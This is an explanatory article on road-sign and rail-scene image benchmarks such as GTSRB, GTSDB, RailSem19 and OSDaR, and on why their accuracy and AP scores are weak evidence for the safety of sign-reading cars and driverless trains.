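# Traffic-sign and rail-scene image benchmarks as evidence of safe perception

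## What an image benchmark measures and what a safety claim needs

An image benchmark is a fixed set of labelled images with a fixed scoring rule, and researchers use it to compare programs that interpret pictures. Public image sets exist for both road and rail. *Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues) describes the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which contains more than 50,000 small pictures of road signs. *RailSem19* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, 2019) presents 8,500 annotated scenes seen from the front of trains and trams.

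People cite scores on such sets when discussing whether software that reads signs or monitors the railway line ahead is safe enough to use. A score is a measure of how often a program agreed with the labels on one set of pictures. A safety claim is a prediction of how often a system in service will fail in a way that can hurt someone. Basing such a prediction on a score requires several more pieces of information, most of which are not in the image set.

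Cars use sign-reading software in two ways. In driver assistance, it displays a speed limit or warns about it, and the driver can still read the sign. Stallkamp and colleagues noted in 2012 that such systems were already on sale in new mid-range and high-end cars, though often for only some signs. In automated driving, the car's control system uses the reading directly, and there may be nobody watching.

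*Railroads as Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes the five grades of automation (GoA) that railways use. At GoA 0 the driver does everything. At GoA 1 an automatic protection system supervises manual driving, and at GoA 2 software controls traction and braking while a driver supervises. A GoA 3 train has no driver but still carries staff. At GoA 4 everything is automatic, including supervision of the line and the response to emergencies.

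Driverless metros have run for decades because restricted access and platform doors let the operator assume a clear track. Bätz, Klasek and colleagues (2026) point out in *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* that conventional lines rarely allow that assumption, because they have level crossings and open platforms, and trams share the street with other traffic. A driverless train on such a line needs sensors that can find a person or a car on the track.

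### How a benchmark is made

GTSRB is drawn from about ten hours of video recorded while driving around Germany in daylight. A car passing one sign produces 5 to 250 pictures of it, many nearly identical. A run of pictures of one physical sign is a sign sequence (the GTSRB term is "track", which could be confused with rails). Thirty evenly spaced pictures were kept from each sequence, and shorter sequences were dropped. Every kind of sign with fewer than nine sequences left was then dropped too. That last rule is sensible for training and comparing programs, since a handful of examples is too few to learn or measure much from. It also removes some rare conditions, meaning classes, scenes or image disturbances that seldom occur in operation but may cause a dangerous error. Bätz and colleagues instead picked their rail frames by hand for variety, some of them from YouTube videos whose owners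 had given permission.

The annotators' labels depend on the task. In classification, the program identifies what a cropped picture shows, such as a 50 or 70 km/h sign or, in an example from Zendel and colleagues, the direction in which a railway switch is set. In detection, it has to draw a box around each object in a full image and label it, for example as a stop sign at a junction or a person on a platform. In segmentation, it labels every pixel, for example as road or pavement in a street scene, or as low or high vegetation beside a railway line.

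Annotators follow a label policy, the written rules on what to label and how. In RAIL-BENCH, the class "signal" covers light signals that face the camera and excludes static signals. If a program labels a static board as a signal, that therefore counts as a false alarm, regardless of what the board means to a train driver.

The makers then split the images. Developers train their programs on one part, and the makers reserve another, the test set, for scoring. GTSRB keeps all pictures of one physical sign in the same part, because otherwise programs would be tested on near-copies of their training pictures. Bätz and colleagues split their rail images by geography and do not publish the test labels. Entrants upload their predictions, and a website computes the score.

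### Accuracy, intersection over union and average precision

Accuracy is the score for classification. A program that names 985 of 1,000 test pictures correctly has an accuracy of 98.5 percent.

Predicted boxes and pixel regions can be partly right, so detection and segmentation need a measure of overlap. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area shared by the predicted and true regions, divided by the total area they cover together. Suppose the true box is 10 by 10 pixels and the predicted box is the same size but shifted two pixels to the right. They share 80 pixels and together cover 120, so the IoU is 0.67. A detection benchmark counts a box as correct if its IoU is above a set threshold, often 0.5.

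Average precision (AP) builds on this. A detector attaches a confidence to each box, and its user chooses a threshold below which to ignore boxes. Precision is the share of the remaining boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the real objects that they find. Suppose the test images contain four people and the detector returns five boxes:

| Confidence of box | Correct? | Precision down to here | Recall down to here |
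|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1/1 | 1/4 |
| 0.90 | yes | 2/2 | 2/4 |
| 0.70 | no | 2/3 | 2/4 |
| 0.60 | yes | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 0.30 | no | 3/5 | 3/4 |

*Few-Shot Object Detection* (2024) gives a form of AP that multiplies each precision by the gain in recall at that step and adds the results. In this example, that is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69, usually written as 69. The fourth person adds nothing because the detector never found them. Benchmarks commonly average AP over object classes (mean AP, or mAP). *Deep Learning for Generic Object Detection* (2018) explains that benchmarks that follow COCO, a large general-purpose image set, also average over ten IoU minimums from 0.5 to 0.95.

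A detector in service runs at one threshold, though. At 0.8, the detector in the table finds two of the four people and raises no false alarms, while at 0.5 it finds three and raises one false alarm. That difference matters for a train, but the detector's AP is 69 at either setting.

### What an average leaves out

Each of these scores is an average over images, objects or pixels that does not weight errors by their consequences. Stallkamp and colleagues chose an equal penalty for every misclassification because they considered every sign equally important. But the penalty applies per picture, so common signs affect the score more than rare ones, and speed limits make up a third of the set. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 pictures, 20 of which show stop signs, a program that misread all 20 stop signs and nothing else would score 98 percent. A program whose only errors were reading 20 limits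 of 100 km/h as 80 would score the same, though those errors would mostly just delay the driver. Most programs in the GTSRB competition tended to confuse signs within a group, such as one speed limit with another, but even an error of this kind can be dangerous if a program reads a limit of 30 as 80.

Two wrong boxes can have the same IoU but differ in how dangerous they are. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two boxes around a truck ahead. The box that puts the truck farther away than it is may make a car brake late.

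Errors can also concentrate in the part of the image that matters most, where a full-image score can hide them. Bätz and colleagues trained a segmentation network on RailSem19 and tested it on their own images, where it reached an IoU of 84.7 percent for vegetation. In the strip between the two rails, which they could score separately on 65 test images, the figure was 16.7 percent. Much of this is probably due to the label policy, since RailSem19 generally labels plants on the track as track. When they trained the same network on labels that include those plants, the figure between the rails rose by nearly 44 points, while the full-image figure rose by about 5.

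In an earlier simulation study, Liao and colleagues compared detectors' scores with the collision rate of a simulated car. Mean AP, an ordinary detection score, correlated with the collision rate at 0.699 in absolute value, which leaves about half of the variation unexplained. Their own score, which also penalises boxes that place an object too far away or fail to cover it, reached 0.925. The exact gap deserves some caution because the collisions were simulated and the researchers designed the better score themselves. *EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result on another dataset, where its safety score identified critical errors that precision and recall did not capture. Mean AP is only loosely related to danger, but it may be good enough for choosing between two designs.

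### From ranking systems to claiming safety

GTSRB's scoring rule is designed to rank algorithms. Whether the test images are easier to classify than signs on the road hardly matters for a ranking, as long as every entrant gets the same images and the order would be the same elsewhere. A safety claim depends on how high the failure rate is, and it needs four things that no leaderboard provides.

A safety claim needs a defined hazard. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) analyses one for driverless freight trains, in which the system signals "no obstacle" when an obstacle is present.

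A safety claim also needs an operational design domain (ODD), which specifies the conditions the system is designed to work in, including the roads or lines, weather, light and speed. Gleirscher and colleagues consider only freight trains travelling at up to 120 km/h, because they know of no reliable published failure probabilities for camera-based obstacle detection on faster trains.

A safety claim also needs a tolerable failure rate. Gleirscher and colleagues set the rate for their hazard at 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one missed obstacle in ten million hours, and justify this partly by the small number of people a freight train endangers. Tests on images instead give a failure rate per demand, where a demand is one occasion on which the system must perceive something correctly. Converting between the two rates requires knowing how often demands arise. If a train meets an obstacle once in 10,000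 hours, the system can miss at most one obstacle in a thousand and stay within 10⁻⁷ per hour. A car that passes 50 speed-limit signs an hour and misreads one in a thousand makes an error every 20 hours, and whether that is tolerable depends on what the car does after misreading a sign.

The hardest item to supply is a reason to expect the same failure rate in operation as in the test. Even a test with no failures leaves an upper confidence bound, the highest failure rate compatible with the result at a stated confidence. That bound holds only if the test images are a fair sample of what the system will meet in operation. Any difference between the two is a distribution shift. For example, images from ten hours of daylight in Germany will differ from images taken on a wet November night.

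*Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (Tagiew, 2023) lists the inputs that an explicit risk calculation for a main line would need besides perception data: the timetable, braking properties, route geometry, the probability of obstacles, how far the horn carries, and the load and passengers. The alternative it describes is to show that the system does at least as well as a human driver, which requires measurements of human drivers.

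### From image error to harm

A single misread image seldom hurts anyone, because cameras deliver many frames a second and a tracker, the component that follows objects over time, bridges short gaps in detection. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) considers a car that approaches a stopped car at 40 km/h, with a detector that processes ten laser-scanner (LiDAR) frames a second. The tracker drops the stopped car only after nine missed frames in a row. Using physics and simulation, the paper estimates that the shortest interruption of braking that ends in a crash lasts 0.48 seconds, or five frames, so it takes at least 14 missed frames to cause a crash.

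On frames from KITTI, a public road benchmark, the detector missed the car ahead 5.2 percent of the time in ordinary scenes. Allowing for sampling error raises that rate to 6.7 percent. If misses are independent, the chance of 14 or more in one approach is then about 1 in 87,000. Including crowded scenes and the frequency of such approaches gives an upper limit of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for this one hazard. This limit is a probability per frame, so although the number looks close to the freight-train target, at ten frames a second it comes to about 0.008 per hour, or one crash in some 125 hours. The estimate is pessimistic in places, since it assumes a stopped car at every intersection and counts every approach with 14 misses as a crash.

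It optimistically assumes that misses are independent. Salay and colleagues concede that if the detector misses an unusual car once, it will probably keep missing it. In the extreme case, where all the misses fall on a few odd-looking cars, the system would score the same on the image set, but the 5.2 percent would mean that it never detects about one stopped car in twenty.

Redundancy helps under the same condition. A car can check a sign against a stored map of speed limits, though the map is most likely to be wrong at roadworks, where the sign matters. Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that a single channel relying on machine learning cannot reach the target of 10⁻⁷ per hour. Their design pairs two channels that work differently and reports an obstacle as soon as either channel detects one. They calculate that three such pairs can get below the target using cameras alone. The calculation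 assumes that the channels fail independently, which they say a statistical test must confirm. Two channels that each miss one obstacle in a hundred will together miss one in 10,000 if their failures are unrelated, but one in a hundred if they miss the same obstacles, for example because of fog.

The last link is stopping distance, where trains differ sharply from cars. A train cannot steer around an obstacle; it can only brake and sound its horn. Tagiew calculates that a train at 130 km/h, braking at 1 m/s² without delay, needs about 652 metres to stop, and he puts train braking distances at roughly five times those of road vehicles. On his assumptions, a train that detects a stranded car at 600 metres hits it at about 37 km/h, and one that detects it at 500 metres hits it at about 63 km/h. The German standard he cites assumes that a collision above 40 km/h kills the car's driver. Human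 drivers also detect cars too late, at a median distance of 300 metres by day and under 60 metres at night. Tagiew objects that mean AP scores single images and gives no value for a whole approach. He proposes plotting the distance by which a system has detected a given share of obstacles against its false alarms per hour. False alarms matter because on many trains nobody can release the emergency brake before a full stop, and the stopped train blocks the line.

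What a benchmark can contribute to a claim about such a system depends on what the published scores on road signs and rail scenes show. It also depends on how people can judge coverage, the degree to which a test set contains the conditions that matter for safety, and on how test data enter a safety case, the structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

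## Test scores on traffic signs

In 2011 a program classified the signs in GTSRB more accurately than the best human tester, and the top score has since risen slightly. The strength of this result as evidence of safety depends largely on which signs the test contained and what task the human testers had.

### How the makers chose the signs

Stallkamp and colleagues recorded their video on several types of German road in March, October and November 2010. They used one model of camera, which adjusted exposure automatically and took 25 frames a second. They labelled 144,769 pictures of 2,416 physical signs in 70 classes. After they dropped the short sequences and the small classes, 51,840 pictures in 43 classes remained. At 30 pictures per sign, the benchmark contains 1,728 signs and leaves out more than a quarter of those they labelled.

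The rule against sequences of fewer than 30 pictures removed signs that were in view only briefly, which are the signs a system on the road has the fewest chances to read. If the annotators labelled every frame, such a sign was legible for less than 1.2 seconds. The car may have been going fast, or a bend or a lorry may have hidden the sign until late.

The rule against classes with fewer than nine sequences removed 27 of the 70 classes, so a GTSRB score doesn't measure how a program handles them. Every test picture belongs to one of the remaining 43 classes, so the score also doesn't measure whether a program can recognise that a sign is outside those classes. Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues (2025), in *Synset Signset Germany*, generated artificial pictures of 211 classes of German sign, about five times as many as GTSRB covers, including some introduced only in 2020. They also took account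 of 135 supplementary signs, the small panels that can limit a sign to certain hours or vehicles. GTSRB pictures have a margin of only about 10 percent around the sign, which cuts off most of any panel below it.

The cap of 30 pictures per sign kept stop signs, give-way signs and low speed limits from dominating the dataset, since a slow car collects far more pictures of a sign than a fast one. The makers kept 30 pictures rather than one because a sign looks small and coarse at a distance, and the car's motion often blurs it close up.

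They then split the signs in each class at random, using half of the pictures for basic training, a quarter for validation (checking designs during development) and a quarter for the final test. The test set's 12,630 pictures, at 30 per sign, show 421 physical signs. A class with nine sequences, the fewest the filter allowed, has two or three signs in the test.

The test is harder than driving in one respect, because the makers shuffled the test pictures and a program has to judge each one alone, whereas a car can combine many views of the same sign. But it is much easier in another respect, because somebody has already found the sign and cropped the picture around it.

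### The 2011 competition

Before GTSRB, researchers mostly tested traffic-sign recognition systems on private image collections. Stallkamp and colleagues list published recognition rates between 85 and 97 percent for such systems, but the rates were not comparable. Some systems covered only speed-limit signs, and some rates included detecting the sign as well as classifying it. For two of the systems, it was unclear whether images of the same physical sign appeared in both the training and test sets.

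The competition had two stages. In the first, teams uploaded results to a website and saw their scores at once, initially with no limit on attempts. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues report in *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark* that a few participants flooded the leaderboard, apparently with slightly different settings of the same program. Tuning a program against the test set in this way can raise its score without making it better at reading new signs, and the organisers imposed a limit of ten submissions while the stage was still running. The two best programs reached 98.98 and 98.97 percent. People reached 98.81 percent, according to Sermanet and LeCun (2011) in *Traffic sign recognition with multi-scale convolutional networks*. For the final, at a conference later that year, the organisers used previously unpublished test pictures.

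The table gives the percentage of test pictures classified correctly in the final, overall and by group of signs. Derestriction signs mark the end of a limit or ban. "Unique" signs, such as the yellow diamond that gives right of way, each have a distinctive appearance.

| Signs | Committee of networks | Best human | Average human | Multi-scale network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 99.46 | 99.22 | 98.84 | 98.31 | 96.14 |
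| Speed limits | 99.47 | 98.32 | 97.63 | 98.61 | 95.95 |
| Other prohibitions | 99.93 | 99.87 | 99.93 | 99.87 | 99.13 |
| Derestriction | 99.72 | 98.89 | 98.89 | 94.44 | 87.50 |
| Mandatory | 99.89 | 100.00 | 99.72 | 97.18 | 99.27 |
| Danger | 99.07 | 99.21 | 98.67 | 98.03 | 92.08 |
| Unique | 99.22 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 98.63 | 98.73 |

*Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) describes the winning program, a committee of 25 neural networks. The team made five versions of each picture, the original and four with differently adjusted contrast, and trained five networks on each version. Throughout training, they randomly shifted, rotated and rescaled the pictures, which makes a network less dependent on the sign's exact position. To classify a new picture, they averaged the outputs of all 25 networks.

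The multi-scale network is a single network that feeds both fine and coarse image features into its final decision. The random forest takes a majority vote among 500 decision trees, which work from a hand-designed description of the edges in the picture. Stallkamp and colleagues also ran a simple linear classifier on the same edge description as a baseline, and it reached 95.68 percent accuracy. The winner's accuracy was less than 4 percentage points higher than that of this baseline, which needs little computation.

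The Institut für Neuroinformatik in Bochum, which runs the leaderboard, lists one later entry above the committee, a neural network that scored 99.71 percent. The network has three "spatial transformers", which learn to straighten and centre the sign before classification.

### What "better than human" meant

Stallkamp and colleagues measured human performance in two ways. First, 32 people classified randomly chosen test pictures in chunks of 400, with each picture in the test set shown once across the group. Their average accuracy was 98.84 percent. Some of them may have been given harder pictures than others, so the researchers also tested eight people on the same 500 validation pictures and picked the one who did best. That person classified the entire test set over several sessions and scored 99.22 percent.

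The testers saw each picture at its original size, enlarged, and enlarged with stronger contrast, then clicked one of 43 buttons to classify it. In the first stage of the competition, the program moved on after a single click, and some testers reported giving accidental answers. The organisers planned to fix this for the final.

In *Multi-column deep neural network for traffic sign classification*, Ciresan, Meier and colleagues describe the committee's score as a "better-than-human recognition rate". The 2012 technical report by Cireşan and colleagues claims that the committee beats humans by a factor of two. The committee got 0.54 percent of the pictures wrong and the average human tester got 1.16 percent wrong, so the claim holds for the average tester. The best tester got 0.78 percent wrong, which is about 1.4 times the committee's error rate.

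The committee misclassified 68 pictures and the best tester about 99. Stallkamp and colleagues calculate a probability of 0.014 that a difference this large would arise by chance between two equally good classifiers. But their calculation treats the pictures as independent, and a few difficult signs with 30 pictures each could account for most of the gap, so the evidence that the committee was really better, even at this task, is weaker than that probability suggests.

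The committee beat the best tester overall because it did better on speed-limit signs, which weakens the result further. On the roughly 4,200 speed-limit pictures in the test, the committee made about 22 errors and the tester about 70. On all the other signs together, the committee made about 46 errors and the tester 28.

The person had trouble with speed limits mostly because low resolution makes digits hard to tell apart. The best tester made no mistakes on signs more than 45 pixels across, and the average tester made none above 75 pixels. A driver who cannot make out a distant number can usually read it a moment later. The programs, however, did somewhat worse on the largest pictures, possibly because of motion blur and double images. The test set contains few pictures of that size, so one badly photographed sign could have caused much of the drop.

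Stallkamp and colleagues caution that the experiment was unfamiliar to the testers and did not reflect real traffic. A driver knows what kind of road this is and what the last sign said, and sees the sign in motion rather than as a cropped still. But the test also favored people in one way, because the testers looked straight at every sign and drivers sometimes don't. The experiment compared how well programs and people named small and often poor pictures. It did not measure how often drivers misread or overlook signs, which one would need to know before calling a sign-reading program safer than a driver.

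### Where the errors fell

More than 15 percent of the committee's errors came from pictures of one right-of-way diamond, which was so overexposed that its yellow centre had mostly disappeared. The committee misread about half of those pictures. A few other errors involved reflections or graffiti. In two cases the sign was off centre because an annotator had drawn the box inaccurately. People read all of these images easily.

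More than 70 percent of the best tester's errors were on speed limit signs, and most of the rest were on danger signs. Typical mistakes were confusing the exclamation mark on a general warning sign with a traffic light, or a bend with a crossing deer. At low resolution, the two signs in each pair look like similar patterns of dark pixels in a red triangle.

For a system that combines frames, the distribution of errors across signs matters. Suppose such a system took a simple majority vote over the committee's answers for the 30 pictures of each sign. It would misread a sign only if at least 16 of those answers were wrong, so the committee's 68 errors could make it misread at most four of the 421 signs. The share of signs misread could therefore be anything from zero to nearly 1 percent. Stallkamp and colleagues do not report errors per sign.

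More encouragingly, Cireşan and colleagues found that the committee's second choice was right in over 80 percent of its errors. Its confidence also tended to be low when it was wrong. Discarding the 1 percent of pictures with the lowest confidence cuts the error rate on the rest from 0.54 to 0.24 percent, and discarding 6.67 percent leaves a single error. This could be very useful for a car, which can discard a doubtful frame and wait for the next one. But the researchers chose those cut-offs using the test set, where they already knew which answers were wrong, and a new set of signs would probably need different ones. Waiting for another frame may also not help if the doubtful frames all show the same sign, as they might with the overexposed diamond.

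The weaker programs show that a high overall score can hide poor results on one group of signs. The random forest got 96.14 percent overall but misread one in eight pictures of derestriction signs. That estimate is rough because the sample seems to be small. The percentages in that row all fit a total of 360 pictures, which would be just twelve physical signs, so a program that always misread one of them would lose more than 8 points in the group.

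### Finding the sign first

Classifying signs well is of little use in a car that cannot locate them. In *Detection of Traffic Signs in Real-World Images*, Houben, Stallkamp and colleagues (2013) addressed detection with the German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark (GTSDB). They argued that one might regard classification "as solved" if detection were perfect.

GTSDB has 900 full street images with 1,206 signs, recorded near Bochum in spring and autumn 2010, by day and at dusk, in varied weather. The test set has 300 of these images, with 360 signs. Nearly every physical sign appears only once, so the images are much closer to independent trials than those in GTSRB. The signs measure 16 to 128 pixels on their longer side.

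A program has to draw a box around every sign in one category (prohibitory, danger or mandatory). A box counts if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.6. The program does not have to read the sign, so for a speed limit it only needs to find a white disc with a red rim. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is closely related to AP.

Eighteen teams took part, and the best results were again close to perfect. Three teams scored 100 percent on prohibitory signs, and two of them also did so in one other category, but no team did so in all three. Mandatory signs were the hardest, and the three leading teams scored 100, 96.98 and 92 percent on them. Houben and colleagues suggest that the blue of these signs is hard to distinguish in natural scenes and that the signs stand low enough for vandals to reach. An older general-purpose detector that the organisers ran for comparison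 scored 90.81 percent on prohibitory signs but under 47 percent in the other two categories.

A perfect score here has practical limits. The team with two perfect scores and one of 99.91 percent needed several seconds per image, and a car at 100 km/h covers about 28 metres each second. The organisers also had to correct the training labels. Their news log, Institut für Neuroinformatik's *The German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark*, lists six signs that they added after remarks from participants, and one sign whose class they had recorded wrongly. Four of the six were close to the minimum size, and the other two were well hidden.

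Some researchers took these results to mean that detection was largely solved too. Møgelmose, Liu and Trivedi (2014), in *Traffic sign detection for U.S. roads*, checked this by training one of the winning types of detector on American signs. Their version found 93 percent of the prohibitory signs in GTSDB, compared with the original team's 100 percent. In American images it found 93.6 percent of stop signs but only 47.7 percent of speed-limit signs, which have no distinctive colour or shape. It also raised 1.64 false alarms per frame when searching for speed-limit signs.

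They also measured how often a system finds a physical sign at some point as the car drives past, which GTSRB and GTSDB do not measure. They added a tracker that reports a sign once the detector has found it in three consecutive frames. Together, the detector and tracker caught 76 of 77 stop signs and 60 of 62 warning signs, with three false reports in total. They did not try the tracker on speed limit signs because the detector missed too many. For stop signs, the detection rate was about 94 percent per picture and nearly 99 percent per sign. That is a good result, but a car that misses one stop sign in 77 would still need another way to know about the junction.

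### Larger and more varied sets

Researchers have since built sign collections for many other countries. *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification* (Ertler, Mislej and colleagues, 2019) compares its collection with sets from China, Russia, Sweden, Belgium and the United States. The size of these sets is a poor guide to their variety. The Russian set has about 179,000 video frames but only 15,630 different signs, and only 45 of the Chinese set's 221 classes have more than 100 examples.

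The Mapillary set has 100,000 street images from around the world, about 52,000 of them fully labelled by annotators. Ertler and colleagues took the images from an online platform where the public uploads street photographs. They gave each continent a quota, included both urban and rural areas, and chose locations far apart so that the same sign would rarely appear twice. The cameras came from more than 200 manufacturers. The set distinguishes 313 classes of sign, and Ertler and colleagues withhold the labels of the 10,544 test images.

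The Mapillary researchers' own baseline, a detector followed by a separate classifier, reached a mean AP of 83.4 over the 313 classes. This score is not directly comparable to the 99.46 percent on GTSRB, because the Mapillary task includes finding the sign and mean AP gives a rare class as much influence as a common one. Judging by the two scores, though, the broader task seems to have much more room for improvement. Image resolution also matters a lot. For finding signs without naming them, the better of the two detectors had an AP of 74 on small signs in images up to 4,000 pixels wide, and about 57 when the researchers limited the images to 2,048 pixels.

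Even on this set, the score leaves out difficult cases. The annotators marked about 85,000 of the roughly 257,500 signs in the fully labelled images as ambiguous, because the signs were too small, too blurred or too well hidden for anyone to classify. Tens of thousands more belong to types outside the 313 classes. The mean AP of 83.4 does not count any of these signs, although a car still has to respond sensibly when it encounters them on the road.

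### Scores near the ceiling

On GTSRB's 12,630 test pictures, a hundredth of a percentage point is just over one picture. The gap between the committee's 99.46 percent and the leaderboard's 99.71 percent is about 32 pictures, and the test set has about 30 pictures of each sign. Random differences between training runs can plausibly change a score by several pictures, as can a few inaccurate boxes. The organisers also planned to publish the complete dataset after the 2011 final, and developers who have the test labels can, even unintentionally, choose a design that happens to suit those 421 signs. The top scores are therefore a poor guide to which system reads signs better. The small number of signs also limits how low a failure rate the test could demonstrate.

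GTSRB is still used for other purposes. Sielemann and colleagues compare their artificial images with its real photographs to judge how realistic the artificial ones are. The benchmark's age is hardly a drawback here, because the comparison needs only a fixed and familiar set of real signs. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026), which presents a newer and larger dataset, treats strong scores on existing benchmarks as a starting point and warns that they may not carry over to real roads.

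Researchers also use GTSRB to compare methods that need little computing power, whose scores are low enough for differences to show. In *Comparing Performance of Preprocessing Techniques for Traffic Sign Recognition Using a HOG-SVM*, Vieira (2024) tested seven ways of preparing the pictures for a classifier that runs on an ordinary laptop. The best raised accuracy on the official test set from 89.65 to 91.25 percent, or about 200 more pictures classified correctly. Vieira also cites a claim of 99.91 percent for another group's neural network, which would leave about 11 errors in the whole test set.

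In the same experiment, Vieira made a validation set without splitting by physical sign, by shuffling the training pictures and holding back a fifth of them. This almost certainly put pictures of the same sign in both the training and validation sets. The best method scored 99.29 percent on the validation pictures, misreading one in 140, but it misread one in 11 pictures of signs it had never seen. Vieira suggests overfitting, class imbalance or a difference in the data as reasons for the gap, but near-copies of training pictures in the validation set probably explain much of it.

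## Test scores on rail scenes

Programs score much lower on rail scenes than on traffic signs. The best detector tested in RAIL-BENCH has an AP of 71.2 for people and 35.1 for railway signals. Rail researchers started later than road researchers and have far less public data. RailSem19, which its makers believe was the first public dataset for interpreting scenes from a train, appeared eight years after the GTSRB competition. Because rail scores are still far below the maximum, they can separate good designs from bad ones. How much the scores show about danger on the line depends on what the datasets' makers filmed and how they labelled it.

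### How the makers chose the RailSem19 pictures

Rail enthusiasts film journeys from the driver's cab and post the videos online. Zendel and colleagues found more than 1,000 suitable videos and obtained the right to use 530 of them, either through a permissive licence or by asking the owner. These videos show over 350 hours of train and tram journeys in 38 countries, in all seasons and varied weather. The cameras and mounting positions differ widely. In these respects they are much more varied than GTSRB, which comes from one model of camera in one country.

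Successive frames from a train look very alike, so the researchers had to remove near-copies. They took about half a million frames at a constant rate and wrote a similarity measure for forward motion. When a train moves ahead, the middle of one frame grows to fill the next, so the measure compares each frame with both its neighbours and the central parts of its neighbours. It also compares the frame with 84 random frames from the same video. The researchers set the cut-offs by hand and had about 60,000 frames left. They looked through these and threw out about four in five, leaving roughly 10,100. They held some back for future competitions and published 8,500.

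The filter favours frames in which level crossings, platforms and switches appear large, and Zendel and colleagues report that it has serious problems with fast curves. This selection is useful for training, because frames of plain track add little. But a train may need several hundred metres to stop, and a set chosen for large, close objects is a weak test of perception at that distance. Because of the selection, the set also can't be used to estimate how often a train meets a given situation.

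The planned competition does not seem to have taken place. The same group distributes the data through the WildDash website, which offers no benchmark test set or public ranking for RailSem19. Research teams make their own training and test splits, so two published scores on RailSem19 may come from different test images.

### Two kinds of label

Annotators first drew more than 110,000 shapes by hand. They traced each rail as a curve, put boxes around switches, signals and signs, and outlined trains and platforms.

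RailSem19 also has dense labels, which assign a class to every pixel. Software produced most of them. A network trained on Mapillary Vistas, a collection of street scenes, labelled the background, including the sky, plants, roads and people. A program then painted the hand-drawn rails on top, giving each curve a width that shrank in proportion towards the horizon. It also matched the two rails of each track, correctly in about 80 percent of cases. People fixed the wrong pairs, inspected all the automatic labels and corrected the faults they found.

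The labels for people and cars therefore depend partly on what a road-trained network could recognise from a train. If both the network and the inspector missed a distant track worker, that person is labelled as background, and a better program that finds the worker loses points. To guard against this kind of bias, Zendel and colleagues initially trained their own test network on a different street dataset, Cityscapes, so that it would not share its training with the network used for labelling.

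### How few people and vehicles block the rails

Annotators also outlined anything that hides part of a rail from the camera. They marked 10,875 poles, 291 fences and 3,920 objects of no listed type. People and road vehicles account for only 479 outlines (234 single persons, 62 groups of people, 172 cars and 11 trucks) in a set with 58,322 labelled rails.

The dense labels include people anywhere in the picture, but only 6 percent of frames contain any. Even this number overstates how many frames show an obstacle on the track. A passenger near a platform edge can hide the rail behind them without being on the track, and so can a car on a road beside the line. In *RailVQA*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on RailSem19 and added their own labels for pedestrians and vehicles.

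For the segmentation baseline, Zendel and colleagues drew 4,000 images at random and used 3,000 for training, 500 for validation and 500 for testing. Their network reached a mean IoU of 57.6 percent over the 19 classes. It had reached 62.7 percent on Cityscapes before they retrained it on rail images. The results for single classes vary enormously:

| Class | IoU (percent) |
|---|---|
| Sky | 94.7 |
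| Vegetation | 84.1 |
| Rail track | 81.9 |
| Cars | 50.6 |
| People | 46.7 |
| Traffic lights | 36.8 |
| Trucks | 20.7 |

An IoU of 46.7 percent for people doesn't measure how many people the network missed. The network could have found everyone but outlined them badly, or outlined half of them well and missed the rest. The figure is also uncertain because only about 30 of the 500 test images show anyone, if people appear in 6 percent of them, as they do in the whole set. The network took 512 by 512 pixel images as input, so the researchers probably shrank each image to about an eighth of its original pixel count, which would leave a distant person only a few pixels wide.

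The random split may have made the test easier. With 4,000 images from 530 videos, there are between seven and eight per video on average, so most test images probably have a training image from the same journey. Zendel and colleagues do not mention keeping all images from a journey on the same side of the split. They present the results as first impressions and do not claim to have solved any of the tasks.

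A classifier was also tested on whether it could tell from a cropped picture which way a switch was set, which shows only as a small gap beside one of the two movable blades. It was right 67 percent of the time, where guessing would be right about half the time because there were roughly equal numbers of left and right switches. The setting matters to a driverless train because it determines which track is ahead and therefore which objects are in the way. On this evidence, a train should get the setting from the signalling system, which can also provide it.

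Another of their experiments shows that a score can transfer poorly to a different dataset. They trained classifiers on Open Images, a general collection of photographs in which most trains are seen from a platform. The classifiers recognised trains with 98.4 percent accuracy on other Open Images pictures, but only 76.9 percent on RailSem19. For signs, accuracy fell from 98.6 to 57.8 percent. Differences in viewpoint probably account for much of the drop.

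### Later rail datasets

Researchers have since published datasets that cover some of what RailSem19 lacks. The German Centre for Rail Traffic Research and Deutsche Bahn's network company made OSDaR23 and the larger OSDaR26, which combine camera images with laser-scanner and radar data. The Centre also made RailGoerl24, in which actors stand, walk and lie on the track. FRSign contains images of French railway signals, and GERALD contains images of German ones.

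| Dataset | Year of publication | Size | Where and what | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRSign | 2020 | 105,352 frames | French lines | Signals and their states |
| OSDaR23 | 2023 | 1,534 multi-sensor frames | Hamburg, with some staged scenes | 20 classes, including people, rails and signals |
| GERALD | 2023 | 5,000 frames | German main lines | Signals |
| RailGoerl24 | 2025 | 12,205 frames | One test centre, all staged | 33,556 boxes around people |
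| OSDaR26 | 2026 | 15,646 multi-sensor frames | Stations, towns and open country, with some staged scenes | Similar to OSDaR23 |

The frame counts are hard to compare. A multi-sensor frame contains everything the sensors recorded at one instant. In OSDaR23, that is nine camera images, a radar image and a merged laser scan. FRSign has by far the most frames, but Bätz and colleagues consider its effective size much smaller because many of its frames are nearly identical. They put OSDaR23's total recording time at about 154 seconds, during which the vehicle travelled about 426 metres. OSDaR26 has about 29 minutes of recordings.

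Label counts can mislead in the same way. *OSDaR23* (Tagiew, Klasek and colleagues, 2023) lists 73,421 labels for persons, but it counts the same person again for every sensor and every frame. One passenger visible to five sensors for ten seconds, at ten frames a second, accounts for 500 labels. The dataset's 14 motorcycle labels could all belong to one motorcycle.

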